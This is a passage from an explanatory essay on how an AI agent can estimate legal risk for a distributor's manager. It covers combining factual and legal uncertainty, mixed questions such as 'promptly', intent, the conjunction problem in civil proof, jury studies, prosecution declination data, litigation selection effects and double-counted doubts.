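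If Pardo and Allen are right, "a court will read 'waste' broadly" and "the drums contain solvent" are the same kind of claim, so an agent can give each a probability and combine them. But the agent has no special reason to split its estimate between law and fact, and could split it wherever it has good evidence. On Warner's view, a three-way split will often make sense because each part needs different evidence: the log for the delay, statutes and precedents for the meaning of the rule, and past decisions about similar delays for whether this one was prompt.

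Newman's view would also lead an agent to estimate the parts separately. But distinct questions may not be independent, and they may not each have a yes-or-no answer whose probability the agent can multiply by the other's.

### Comparing an uncertain delay with an uncertain limit

Let X be the delay before the regulator gets the notice, and let T be the longest delay that a court would accept as prompt. The agent expects X to be 10 days, with a standard deviation of 3 days, and T to be 12 days, with a standard deviation of 4 days. Assume that X and T are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, a bell curve in which about two-thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average.

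The company breaks the rule if X is greater than T, or in other words if X − T is greater than zero. On average X − T is 10 − 12 = −2 days. Its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 days, so zero is 2/5 = 0.4 standard deviations above the average. If Z is a normal variable with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

P(X > T) = P(Z > 0.4) ≈ 0.34

An agent that splits this question into a factual probability and an interpretive one, then multiplies them, would get less than a quarter of the right answer. Its best guesses are 12 days for the limit and 10 days for the delay. It would find a 0.25 chance that the delay is over 12 days and a 0.31 chance that the limit is under 10 days, which multiply to 0.08.

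The multiplication is correct, but 0.08 is the probability that the delay is over 12 days *and* the limit is under 10. The company can break the rule in many other ways, which the shortcut leaves out. For example, an 11-day delay is too long if the limit is 9 days, and a 14-day delay is too long if the limit is 13. The mistake could easily change the manager's decision, because 0.08 is the correct probability for a notice that goes out five days earlier.

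Ignoring either doubt is also a mistake, though a smaller one here. If the agent treats the limit as exactly 12 days, it gets a 0.25 probability of a violation. If it treats the delay as exactly 10 days, it gets 0.31. If it does both, it will conclude that the notice is certainly on time. Extra doubt raises the probability of a violation in this example because the agent's best guess is that the notice is on time. If the expected delay were 14 days, doubt about the limit would lower the probability from 0.75 to 0.66.

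Court decisions can narrow the range of possible limits without setting an exact one. Warner describes a man convicted of failing to tell the sheriff that he no longer had a fixed residence. An appeals court accepted that he had been away for between 7 and 12 days but reversed the conviction, because an absence of that length wasn't enough to show that he had given up his home. Suppose a court with authority over the distributor rules that an 8-day delay is always prompt. The agent can then rule out every limit below 8 days, and the probability of a violation falls from 0.34 to 0.24.

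As with repeated shipments of drums, it also matters whether the legal answer is the same in every case. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 notices with delays that vary in the same way. If a different judge sets a new limit for each notice, about 340 will be late. If one appeals court sets a single limit for all of them, about 750 will be late under an 8-day limit, but only about 23 under a 16-day limit. An agent that sends many notices therefore has a strong reason to find out whether a court is about to set a general limit.

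### Three ways to estimate a mixed element

One solution is to add a separate application step, in which the agent divides the possible delays into bands and estimates how likely a court is to call a delay in each band too long. The probabilities in the third column of this table come from the two bell curves, but a lawyer could estimate them directly.

| Delay | Chance of this delay | Chance a court finds it too long | Product |
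|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 days | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 7 to 10 days | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 10 to 13 days | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Over 13 days | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.34, apart from rounding. The calculation applies the chain rule to each band, which works because the legal question in each row assumes a particular range of delays. This method also makes new information easy to use. If someone finds a dated email showing that the delay will be 14 days, the agent needs only the chance that a court would reject a 14-day delay, which is 0.69.

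Bands become unmanageable when many facts matter. Holmes thought a judge could give the jury instructions covering every version of the facts it might find. The torts scholar Francis Bohlen objected in 1924 that nobody could anticipate the "innumerable combinations of circumstances", as Newman reports. An agent would have the same problem if the answer depended on the size of the leak, the weather, the distance to the nearest well and what the company had told its neighbors.

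Another solution is a joint estimate, which treats the delay and the limit as a pair and allows for a relationship between them. A complicated leak may take longer to report, and a court may allow more time for it. If the correlation between X and T is 0.5, the standard deviation of X − T becomes

√(3² + 4² − 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 4) ≈ 3.6

and the probability of a violation falls to 0.29. If the correlation is −0.5, perhaps because careless companies are slow and courts give them less time, the probability rises to 0.37. The bands can account for this too, provided that the agent asks what each delay suggests about the leak before it estimates how a court would react.

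A joint estimate needs a scale, which is its weakness because some legal standards don't have one. A number of days is easy to compare with a limit in days, but "reasonable care" has no natural unit. An agent could invent a carefulness score and a passing mark, but the result would look precise while depending on numbers that nobody could check.

The agent can also make a holistic estimate of this element alone by asking how likely a court is to find that the company didn't notify the regulator promptly. Juries usually work similarly. The judge explains the standard in general terms, and the jurors reach one conclusion without listing each fact that led to it. Warner thinks most people judge other drivers this way, deciding "that was unsafe" without first estimating a speed.

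A holistic estimate can account for facts that don't fit on one scale, but it doesn't show whether the 34% comes mainly from the poorly kept log or the vague rule. The manager needs to know that before she decides whether to look for the missing date or call a lawyer. The agent also has to redo the estimate whenever it learns something new. The estimate already includes doubt about the delay, so combining it with a separate factual probability would count that doubt twice.

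For "promptly", the application step is probably the best default, because the main fact is a number and the manager can see how the length of the delay affects the answer. A joint estimate is worth the extra work when the facts and the standard are likely to be correlated. For "reasonable care" in an unusual situation, a holistic estimate of that element is often less misleading than a detailed calculation. The agent can still estimate the other elements separately.

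### Intent

Intent looks like a question of fact, and the Supreme Court treated it as one in *Pullman-Standard*. Warner explains that what a person knew or meant to do is something that happened, even though nobody else can observe it directly. Apart from the person's own testimony, the evidence of intent is almost always circumstantial.

The hard part is that the agent has to know what state of mind the law requires before it can ask whether someone had it. Suppose anyone who "knowingly" breaks the waste rule commits a more serious offense. Assume that the drums do contain solvent and that the transfer is unlawful. There is a 0.7 chance that a court would require only that the manager knew about the solvent, and a 0.3 chance that it would also require her to know that the law counted it as waste. The agent puts the chance that she knows about the solvent at 0.5, and the chance that she knows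 both things at 0.1. The probability that she has the required knowledge is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

Starting with the legal question is easier here, because each reading of "knowingly" makes a different fact relevant. A single probability that she "had the intent" would mean very little until the agent had chosen a reading.

Some mental elements also require a judgment about the person's beliefs. Whether a buyer relied on a salesman's lie is a fact about the buyer, but Warner treats whether that reliance was reasonable as an evaluative determination. Self-defense often requires a fear that is both actual and reasonable.

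English law has a similar two-part test for dishonesty. A court first finds out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, then judges his conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. The UK Supreme Court set out this test in 2017, when it ruled against Phil Ivey, a professional gambler who had won £7.7 million at a London casino. Ivey had tricked the dealer into turning valuable cards so that he could recognize them by tiny differences in the patterns on their backs. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely believed this wasn't cheating, but the Supreme Court held that it was. An agent could give a factual probability to what someone knew or believed, but whether his conduct was dishonest by ordinary standards is as much a mixed question as whether something was done "promptly".

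The agent's advice can also change the mental element it is trying to estimate. Before the manager asks about the drums, she may not realize they could contain solvent. Once the agent tells her there is a 60% chance, she can no longer claim that the possibility never occurred to her. If she then refuses to have a drum opened because she would rather not know, she may worsen her position. American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A 60% chance may not be high enough. Even so, the agent should estimate what the manager will know when the drums leave, not what she knew when she asked.

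If the agent acts without consulting anyone, it isn't clear whose knowledge counts. The agent can ask whether the conduct would be a legal wrong if a human did it, but it still has to decide what that imaginary human knows. If the human knows everything in the agent's files, that may include a purchase record that no employee has read in years. If the human knows only what the manager knows, an agent could make its conduct look innocent by telling the manager less.

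## How courts combine the elements of a claim

A neighbor says the leaking drum has ruined her well and sues the distributor. To win, she must prove that the company was careless with the drum and that its leak contaminated her water. The agent gives each element a probability of 0.6 and treats them as independent, so by the chain rule the probability that both are true is 0.36, and the company probably didn't wrong her. But most civil plaintiffs only have to show that their case is more likely true than not, and each element passes that test. A court that applies the test to each element separately may well find the company liable.

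Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. It matters to the agent because 0.36 can be a poor forecast of what a court would decide, even if it is the right probability that the company broke the law.

### Where the problem comes from

*The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) traces the problem to two rules that people often assume together. Under the first, a plaintiff wins if each element is more likely than not, and under the second, she wins only if her whole claim is. The neighbor wins under the first rule and loses under the second. The gap between the probability of each element and that of the whole claim grows with the number of elements. Three independent elements at 0.6 give a whole-claim probability of 0.216, and a plaintiff with four would need about 0.84 on each to reach 0.5.

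In *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases*, Allen and Lively (2004) calculate how often the element-by-element rule leads to mistaken verdicts. If courts decided many cases like the neighbor's in favor of the plaintiff, and the estimates were accurate, 36% of the verdicts would be right and 64% would be wrong. This error rate applies only to marginal claims. A claim with two elements at 0.9 has an 81% chance of being true and wins under either rule, so the rule's effect on overall accuracy depends on how many plaintiffs barely prove their elements.

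Schwartz and Sober resolve the contradiction by treating proof of each element as necessary but not sufficient, an idea they credit to a 1986 essay by Dale Nance. The neighbor would lose if she failed on either element, but proving each to a probability of 0.6 wouldn't guarantee her a win, because the jury would still have to decide whether her whole claim was probably true. This approach requires no change to probability theory.

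Whether courts follow this rule is disputed. Allen and Lively think the law clearly requires juries to apply the standard to each element separately. They cite an unbroken line of Florida cases that require plaintiffs to prove each essential element, and they found no Florida case that mentions proving the elements jointly. They also cite a federal model instruction under which jurors must find for the defendant if the plaintiff fails to prove any one element.

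But these authorities mostly address what happens when an element fails, not whether the plaintiff must win when every element succeeds, so they fit Schwartz and Sober's reading just as well. Some instructions go further, such as one from Washington, D.C. that requires a verdict for the plaintiff if she proves each element. Schwartz and Sober surveyed instructions across the country and concluded that most jurisdictions don't clearly create the conflict, although forms that make jurors answer a separate question about each element can reintroduce it. An agent predicting a jury's verdict therefore needs to read the local instructions.

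### Dependence among elements

The 0.36 is also correct only if carelessness and contamination are unrelated, and they probably aren't. If the company left the drum leaking for weeks, more solvent escaped and more of it could have reached the well. If the chance that the leak contaminated the well is 0.75 when the company was careless, the chance that both elements are true is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

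Schwartz and Sober argue that most elements of most claims are related in this way, and that writers on the conjunction problem have exaggerated it by using independent elements. They rely partly on evidence law, which treats a fact as relevant to another if it changes that fact's probability. This is also what it means for the two to be dependent. They suspect that some scholars have confused probabilistic independence with logical independence. A company can be careless without harming anyone, and harm someone without being careless, but learning that it was careless still makes harm more likely.

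Some elements of a claim include others. Lawyers often split carelessness into a duty of care and a breach of that duty. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the company owed the neighbor a duty and a 0.6 chance that it owed her one and breached it. The chance of both elements is 0.6, because there can be no breach without a duty. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.6 would give 0.48 and make her case look weaker only because a lawyer had listed the duty separately.

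Dependence between elements narrows the gap between their individual probabilities and the probability of the whole claim, but doesn't close it. The neighbor's whole claim is more likely than not only if the chance of contamination, given carelessness, is above 0.83. One element can also make another less likely. In a fraud case, a buyer may have to prove that the seller knew about a defect and that she reasonably believed his denial. The more obvious the defect, the more likely he knew about it and the less reasonable it was for her to believe him. Schwartz and Sober make a good case that dependence is common, but they argue from the wording of claims and don't measure the strength of the dependence.

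### Defending the element-by-element rule

Other scholars accept that courts decide each element separately and try to justify the practice. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen started the modern debate with a 1977 book, in which he argued that ordinary probability theory deals with how often repeatable events occur, whereas a trial reconstructs an event that happened once. He proposed a different system of inductive reasoning for trials.

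Ordinary probabilities can also express how strongly the evidence supports a claim about one past event, like the agent's 0.6 for the solvent in the drums. A new system also doesn't stop mistakes from adding up. If a court is wrong about carelessness in some cases and about contamination in others, its verdict is wrong in both groups. Allen and Lively think this flaw made Cohen's proposal fail.

In *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2017), law professor Kevin Clermont uses a logic that allows statements to be partly true. He argues that a claim is as strong as its least likely element, so if carelessness is at 0.6 and contamination is at 0.7, the claim is at 0.6. The whole claim therefore meets the standard of proof if every element does.

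This has some appeal for elements that are a matter of degree. Schwartz and Sober discuss an example from Clermont in which Tom is 60% likely to have caused an accident, and whoever caused it was 70% at fault. If being 70% at fault is enough for liability, the only doubt left is whether Tom caused the accident, so 60% is the correct probability that he is liable. But Clermont has then in effect rounded the 70% up to 100%, and ordinary multiplication gives the same answer: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

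For yes-or-no facts, the weakest-element rule usually gives too high a figure. The probability of the least likely element is the highest probability that all the elements can have together (the upper Fréchet bound). The rule is therefore right about the neighbor's claim only if the less likely of carelessness and contamination never occurs without the other. This is true even though the events are in the past.

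In 2001 Saul Levmore argued that having several jurors reduces the problem. One of his arguments draws on the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that fairly reliable people who judge independently can be much more reliable as a group. For example, suppose a fact is as likely as not, and each of six jurors has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. If all six independently conclude that it is true, the probability rises to 92%. If they do the same for a second, unrelated element, the chance that both are true is 85%, which nearly eliminates the problem.

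His other argument is about voting rules. If ten of twelve jurors must agree, the verdict depends on the tenth most convinced juror, who may put the probability of an element at only 60% while most of the others put it much higher.

Allen and Lively reject both arguments, arguing that Levmore makes ad hoc adjustments to his formal reasoning and misdescribes how litigation works. The assumption of independence also looks weak, because jurors hear the same witnesses and then discuss them, so one convincing liar can mislead all six. The size of a jury also does not explain why a judge sitting alone should decide element by element.

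### Comparing whole explanations

Charles Nesson, writing in 1985, defended the element-by-element rule by pointing out that it picks the most probable single story. The neighbor's case has four possible versions:

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The company was careless and its leak contaminated the well | 0.36 |
| It was careless, but something else contaminated the well | 0.24 |
| It wasn't careless, but its leak contaminated the well | 0.24 |
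| It wasn't careless, and something else contaminated the well | 0.16 |

The neighbor's version is the most likely of the four, but the company wins if any of the other three is true, and together those have a probability of 0.64. Schwartz and Sober make this point using similar figures.

Pardo and Allen, who also doubt the distinction between law and fact, have a broader theory in which factfinders compare the explanations each side offers and accept the more plausible one. Factfinders judge an explanation by qualities such as coherence, simplicity and how much of the evidence it covers. They check whether it includes all the elements only after accepting it. Under this theory, a plaintiff whose account is 40% likely can beat a defendant whose account is 20% likely, even though the plaintiff's account is probably false.

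This plausibly describes how many people reason, and some jury instructions encourage it. Of the 47 sets of civil instructions that Schwartz and Sober examined, 17 told jurors to compare the two sides in some way, 21 described a threshold such as "more probable than not", and nine were ambiguous.

The theory has more trouble when a defendant offers no story. In an example that Schwartz and Sober base loosely on a famous drug case, a man blames his stroke on a cholesterol pill. The manufacturer suggests no other cause and only attacks his experts' methods, but the jury is free to side with it. Pardo and Allen allow jurors to construct explanations neither side offered, but the more of these the jurors consider, the closer they come to asking whether the plaintiff's claim is more likely than not.

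The theory makes the defendant's strategy important to an agent forecasting a case. If the company argues only that an old pipeline contaminated the well, and the jury finds this 20% likely, the neighbor wins because her claim is more likely, at 36%. If the company persuades the jury to count every way her claim could fail, she loses because those possibilities total 64%.

### How lay people combine elements

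Most of this debate concerns how courts ought to reason. In *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, a University of Chicago dissertation, Irvine (2024) tested how ordinary people reason. In the first of four studies, 766 paid online participants read about Bill, who bought a house from Steve and then discovered roots growing into the pipes. Steve had described the plumbing as "excellent". Participants had to decide whether Bill had proved fraud.

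Half the participants saw strong evidence, in which Steve knew that his repair would last only about a year, and half saw weak evidence, in which a plumber had told Steve the repair was permanent. Irvine also varied whether Bill had to prove two elements or four. With strong evidence, 94% of participants found for Bill, compared with 55% with weak evidence. The number of elements made almost no difference, as Bill won 75% of the time with two elements and 74% with four.

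The participants also estimated the probability of each element. Multiplying their own figures gives an average probability for Bill's overall case of 61% with two elements and 48% with four. When Irvine asked them for the probability that Bill had proved his overall case, their answers averaged 66% with two elements and 68% with four.

Multiplication would be wrong if the participants saw the elements as overlapping. Irvine responds to this objection by noting that their ratings of different elements were only moderately correlated, at about 0.57 or less. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the correlation only measures whether people who rated one element highly also rated another highly. Someone can give two elements very different ratings and still believe that one makes the other more likely.

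In the second study, 93 people judged the weak version with four elements. Some read that Bill should win if he proved every element, while others read an instruction that allowed them to find against him anyway. He won 57% of the time under the first wording and 54% under the second, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the wording.

In the third study, Irvine dealt with dependence directly by explaining independence to 251 people and telling them that the two elements of Bill's claim were independent. She gave them the probability of each element in 12 versions of the case, then matched each person's answers to the closest strategy, or to none if the answers were more than 10 percentage points away on average.

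| Closest strategy | Participants |
|---|---|
| Averaging the two probabilities | 139 |
| Multiplying them | 21 |
| Using the lower one | 20 |
| Using the higher one | 8 |
| Following one particular element | 18 |
| No clear strategy | 45 |

A short lesson and quiz on probability helped a little. Of the people who took it before judging the cases, 12% multiplied the probabilities, compared with 4% of those who took it afterwards. When each element had a 60% probability, as in the neighbor's case, 78% of participants said Bill should win.

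That result alone doesn't show bad reasoning. Irvine asked for the probability that Bill "has proven" his case, and someone who thinks Bill only needs to prove each element could reasonably give a high answer even if his whole story is probably false. But the participants didn't follow the element-by-element rule consistently either. When one element was at 70% and the other at 40%, about two-thirds said Bill should win, although he had failed to prove a required element. Averaging the two probabilities explains this, since the average is 55%. It also explains why doubling the number of elements had no effect in the first study.

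The fourth study, with 399 participants, replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat likely", and the pattern was similar. Among the 124 people who turned each phrase into a number as they went along, 75 averaged and six multiplied. Another group answered yes or no on each element before deciding the case. When one element was "very unlikely" and the other "somewhat likely", 36% of this group found for Bill, compared with 22% of people who weren't asked about the elements, though one might expect the questions to make people stricter. Across the two groups that judged each element, 72% of people found for Bill at least once after rejecting an element themselves.

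Earlier research had similar results. Irvine describes a 1978 experiment in which Norwegian law students gave combined probabilities that were higher than the products of their separate estimates. Outside law, *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that more experience with the separate events made people's estimates track the true combined probabilities more closely but didn't reduce their tendency to overestimate them.

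Irvine's studies are good evidence that untrained people rarely multiply the probabilities of the elements, but weaker evidence about what courts do. Her participants worked alone for a few dollars at most, without hearing witnesses or deliberating, and she didn't test judges. The third and fourth studies gave participants probabilities that no real juror receives. In the first study, where participants formed their own views, only 41 of the 766 gave every element a probability above 50% when the product of those probabilities was 50% or below, and 33 of them found for Bill. The conflict between the rules may therefore be rare in practice, partly because people who believe one part of a story tend to be confident about the rest.

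### Forecasting a finding

To forecast the neighbor's case, the agent has to separate the probability that an element is true from the probability that the court will find it true. Suppose the agent knows that the court, after hearing all the evidence, will also put carelessness and contamination at 0.6 each. A court that multiplies the two probabilities will get 0.36 and find for the company, while a court that decides each element separately will find for the neighbor. Once the agent knows which method the court uses, the chance of a finding against the company is therefore either zero or 100%, not 36%.

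The agent usually doesn't know how strong the court will find the evidence. Suppose the court is equally likely to rate each of the two elements at 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, independently of the other. The average rating is still 0.6, but there are nine equally likely pairs of ratings. A court that multiplies the two ratings will find for the neighbor in three of them, where the ratings are 0.9 and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.9 twice.

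| How the court combines its ratings | Result if both are 0.6 | Chance of a finding for the neighbor if ratings vary | Share of those findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them | Company wins | 33% | 63% |
| Uses the weakest element | Neighbor wins | 44% | 56% |
| Decides each element separately | Neighbor wins | 44% | 56% |
| Averages them | Neighbor wins | 67% | 47% |

The last column assumes that the court's ratings are well calibrated. The chance that the company actually wronged the neighbor is 36% in every row, because the court's method doesn't affect what happened to her well.

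The weakest-element rule and the element-by-element rule always produce the same verdict, since the lowest rating is above 0.5 exactly when all of them are. Clermont's theory changes how strong a successful claim looks, but an agent that only needs to predict the winner can ignore the difference.

An agent can forecast a court that decides each element separately by multiplying the chances that the court will find each element. The court will rate carelessness above 0.5 in two of the three possibilities, so the chance that it finds carelessness is 0.67, although the chance that the company was careless is 0.6. The chance that it finds contamination is also 0.67, so the chance that it finds both is 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44. If the agent can't tell which method a jury will use, it should calculate the forecast under several. Here the forecasts range from 33% to 67%, and Irvine's results are a reason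 to take the top of that range seriously for a jury.

Better evidence brings the forecasts closer together, because they differ only as a result of doubts that remain after the hearing. If the trial will reveal the truth about both elements, the court will rate each at 0 or 1, and all four methods give the neighbor a 36% chance of winning.

Doubts about the law work differently, because once a judge rules on what a statute means, any remaining doubt about its meaning doesn't affect the verdict. In the original drum example, there was a 0.6 chance that the drums contained solvent and a 0.5 chance that the rule covered it. Suppose a regulator brings a civil case and nobody can test the drums, so the court also puts the chance of solvent at 0.6. It will find that the drums contained solvent, and the outcome will depend only on how it reads "waste". The chance of a finding against the company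 is therefore 0.5, although the probability of a violation is 0.30. In a criminal case, where scholars often put the required certainty at 0.9 or higher, a 0.6 chance of solvent wouldn't be enough to convict. But if inspectors have kept a sample for the court to test, the chance of a finding against the company in a civil case is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

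## Counting the same doubt twice

The 0.30 chance of a finding against the company already accounts for the possibility that the drums contain no solvent. Suppose the agent saves this figure as "legal risk", then a week later mistakes it for the interpretive probability and multiplies it by the 0.6 chance of solvent. The estimate falls to 0.18, below the manager's 20% cut-off, without any new evidence about the drums.

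Double counting means letting one piece of evidence, one doubt or one safety margin affect two or more of the combined figures. It differs from dependence between events, where two separate doubts are correlated. The mistake is easy to make because the figures an agent can look up, such as prosecution rates and win rates, usually measure more than one thing.

### Enforcement rates that contain the merits

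Suppose people report 100 incidents to the inspectors. Fifty are violations, and the inspectors pursue 10 of those and none of the lawful incidents. An agent estimating the sanction probability for a typical report puts the violation probability at 50%, sees that inspectors pursue 10% of reports, and multiplies the two to get 5%. The correct answer is 10%, because that rate already accounts for the lawful reports.

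The 10% already reflects the inspectors' view of the merits, as did the earlier figure of 3 in 100 transfers. Among violations alone, the enforcement probability is 10/50, or 20%, and 0.5 × 0.2 gives the correct 10%. The error gets worse as violations get rarer. If only 12 of the 100 incidents were violations, the agent would calculate 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012, less than an eighth of the right answer.

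The agent often won't know how many of the reports were violations. It can still use the 10% as the sanction probability for a typical report, without multiplying it by anything. But the 10% doesn't apply to violations that nobody reports. If people report only a quarter of violations, the chance that inspectors pursue any given violation is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%.

### What prosecutors' records mix together

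Official statistics have the same problem. According to *Federal Justice Statistics, 2023* (Motivans, 2025), US attorneys declined to prosecute 26.3% of the 103,088 suspects whose matters they concluded in fiscal year 2023. The rate was 1.5% for immigration offenses, 47.5% for regulatory offenses and 53.6% for fraud. Some of the fraud suspects presumably committed no fraud, and the rate doesn't show how many, so an agent can't infer from it that someone who commits fraud has a better than even chance of escaping prosecution after investigators refer the case.

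Prosecutors consider all three doubts when deciding whether to charge someone. A Department of Justice report on crime in Indian country, which includes tribal reservations, quotes the department's rule. A prosecutor should normally bring a case if she believes the conduct is a federal offense and the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. She can still decline if the case serves no substantial federal interest, another jurisdiction can prosecute effectively, or there is an adequate alternative to criminal charges.

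The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics, 2008* (2010) lists the reasons US attorneys recorded for declining to prosecute about 27,600 suspects. The reasons and percentages in this table come from the report, but the last column is an interpretation.

| Recorded reason | Share of suspects declined | What it probably reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 22.8% | Doubt about the facts or about proving them |
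| Lack of criminal intent | 20.2% | Doubt about the facts, the law or both |
| Referred or handled in another prosecution | 19.6% | Enforcement by someone else, in most cases |
| Request by the investigating agency | 11.4% | Unclear |
| No federal offense | 4.5% | Doubt about the law |
| Lack of resources | 4.0% | Enforcement policy |
| Department or US attorney policy | 3.4% | Enforcement policy |
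| Minimal federal interest | 3.1% | Enforcement policy |

Weak evidence, lack of intent and the absence of a federal offense account for almost half of these decisions, and resources, policy and minimal federal interest for only about a tenth. An agent would therefore be badly wrong to treat every declined case as a violation that prosecutors chose to ignore. It would also count people prosecuted by other authorities as having escaped prosecution. If it then multiplied the resulting enforcement probability by its own probability of a violation, it would count many of the doubts about fact and law twice. The mix may well have changed since 2008, so an agent shouldn't use these shares to break down the 2023 rates.

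A more recent figure for hate crimes is similarly mixed. Federal prosecutors declined to prosecute 82% of 1,864 hate crime suspects between 2005 and 2019 (Watermark Out News, *Federal prosecutors declined to prosecute 82% of hate crimes*, 2021). They cited insufficient evidence in 55% of cases and the need to prioritize federal resources in 15%.

Even a detailed list of reasons can't fully separate the doubts. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a father reported that his six-year-old had a black eye after visiting the child's mother. The mother said a baseball had hit the child during a game, and the child confirmed it. Prosecutors declined the case because they had insufficient evidence that she had harmed the child intentionally, but she had very likely done nothing wrong. Washington City Paper points out that "insufficient evidence" can also mean that the police carried out a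 search a court would probably reject, or that the only witness is an officer accused of misconduct. In those cases the suspect may well be guilty.

In 2023 the FBI closed 73 of 792 investigations in Indian country because the matter did "not meet USAO guidelines or statutory definitions" (USAO stands for US attorney's office). This category combines a policy reason for closing a case with a legal one. Conduct that falls outside a statute is lawful under that statute, but a case that doesn't meet a prosecutor's guidelines may still involve a clear violation.

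Better categories of reasons for not prosecuting would help avoid counting the same doubt twice. NBC Washington reports that Matthew Graves, then US attorney for Washington, D.C., broke down the 42% of cases his office didn't prosecute. In 18.2% of all cases the victim didn't want to help, in 13.9% the evidence was insufficient, in 7.2% prosecutors used their discretion, and in 2.9% they found a defense such as self-defense. A defense of that kind is a reason to doubt that the conduct was unlawful, so the 2.9% belongs in the violation probability. A victim's unwillingness to help makes a case harder to prove but is weak evidence about whether a crime took place.

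### Win rates that contain failures of proof

Court records can similarly mislead an agent about the interpretive probability. Suppose regulators brought 100 cases about solvent sent away for reuse. They won 40, lost 30 because they couldn't prove what was in the drums, and lost 30 because the judge held that the rule didn't cover reuse. Their win rate is 40%, but judges reached the legal question in only 70 cases and ruled for the regulators in 40 of them, so the interpretive probability is 40/70, or 57%.

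If there is a 0.6 chance that the drums contain solvent, multiplying by the win rate gives a violation probability of 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. Multiplying by the correct figure gives 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34. The lower estimate includes doubt about the contents twice, once in the 0.6 for these drums and again in the win rate, which reflects doubt about the drums in other people's cases.

The 57% is based on the assumption that judges settled the facts before the law. American courts often start with the law, asking whether a claim would succeed if everything the plaintiff alleged were true. If the judges did that here, they ruled on the law in all 100 cases and found that the rule applied in 70, so the interpretive probability is 70% and the violation probability is 0.42. The same 40 wins and 60 losses are consistent with both 57% and 70%, so the agent has to find out at what stage each case ended.

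### Why tried cases are a skewed sample

Removing the cases that failed for lack of proof still leaves only cases that went to court. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that such cases are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes, because parties settle some kinds of dispute more readily than others.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain how the model works. Every dispute has a place on a line that shows how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the conduct falls on the wrong side of the standard. Both sides know where the standard is, but each makes errors in judging the conduct. If J is the amount at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling, they go to trial only when

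P(plaintiff wins, in her view) − P(plaintiff wins, in the defendant's view) > (C − S) ÷ J

For example, if a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial costs the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the conduct is exactly at the standard, and the defendant thinks it is one standard deviation to the safe side. She estimates 50% and he estimates 16%, so they go to trial. If both judgments were two standard deviations further to the safe side, they would disagree about the conduct by as much as before, but her estimate would be about 2% and his about 0.1%, so they would settle.

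Trials are therefore mostly close calls, which can make the law look more uncertain than it is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 800 involve plainly unlawful conduct, 100 involve plainly lawful conduct, and 100 are close cases, half of them unlawful. The conduct is unlawful in 85% of the disputes. If 2% of the plain cases and 50% of the close ones go to trial, there are 68 trials. Plaintiffs win all 16 of the plainly unlawful cases, neither of the two plainly lawful ones, and 25 of the 50 close ones, for a win rate of 60%. An agent that uses this win rate for a plainly unlawful transfer will seriously underestimate the legal risk.

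Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs' win rate at trial would approach 50% as the parties got better at judging their cases, provided both had the same amount at stake. The evidence for this, their most famous claim, is weak. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find win rates other than 50%, although many can't test the prediction properly because they lack data on settled cases or on each side's stakes. In one of the more sophisticated studies, Waldfogel found that the win rate was very close to 50% where few cases went to trial, but often far from it where many did. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99% of American cases settled. Later research suggests that only about two-thirds do, because judges end many of the others without a trial.

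The broader claim, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has held up much better. Studdert and Mello had experts review medical malpractice files, including those of settled claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. If half of all claims involved an error, about 30% of the trials would involve one.

Malpractice trials contain too many weak claims, but Klerman found that trials in thirteenth-century England contained too many strong ones. For a time, judges there sent privately prosecuted criminal cases to juries even when the parties had already settled, which probably surprised the parties. The juries convicted 82% of defendants in the cases that hadn't settled but only 37% in the cases that had. Thomas (1995), in *The Trial Selection Hypothesis without the 50 Percent Rule*, also found a selection effect in experiments.

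Klerman, Lee and Helland found contrary evidence in one study, which compared settlements and trial awards in New York City cases where lawyers took a share of the winnings. After they allowed for the chance of losing at trial, settlements and awards were worth almost the same, which suggests little or no selection by value.

No standard correction will work for every kind of case, because the direction of the bias varies. One likely reason is that the better-informed party tends to win more of the cases that reach trial. A doctor who knows she made a mistake will often settle, so the doctors who go to trial tend to have stronger defenses. Cases are also filtered before settlement, because some people are much more willing to sue than others. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* models this earlier stage by assuming that willingness to sue varies more among individuals than among companies.

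Win rates still carry some information, although Priest and Klein thought they couldn't reveal anything about the law or the quality of the cases. Siegelman and Donohue found that plaintiffs won a smaller share of employment discrimination trials during recessions, when people with weaker claims were more likely to sue. An agent can learn something from a change in the win rate after a new ruling, even if the win rate itself is a poor interpretive probability. For its own case, it should rely more on the legal reasons in cases with similar facts.

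### Safety margins that compound

Caution can also be counted more than once. If the person who maintains the purchase database, the lawyer and the analyst who studies inspections each raise their probability by a fifth to be safe, the sanction probability rises by 73%. It rose by the same amount when an alarming word made a language model raise all three figures, but here each person adds a margin deliberately, and each margin looks modest. With five steps, the sanction probability would rise by 149%.

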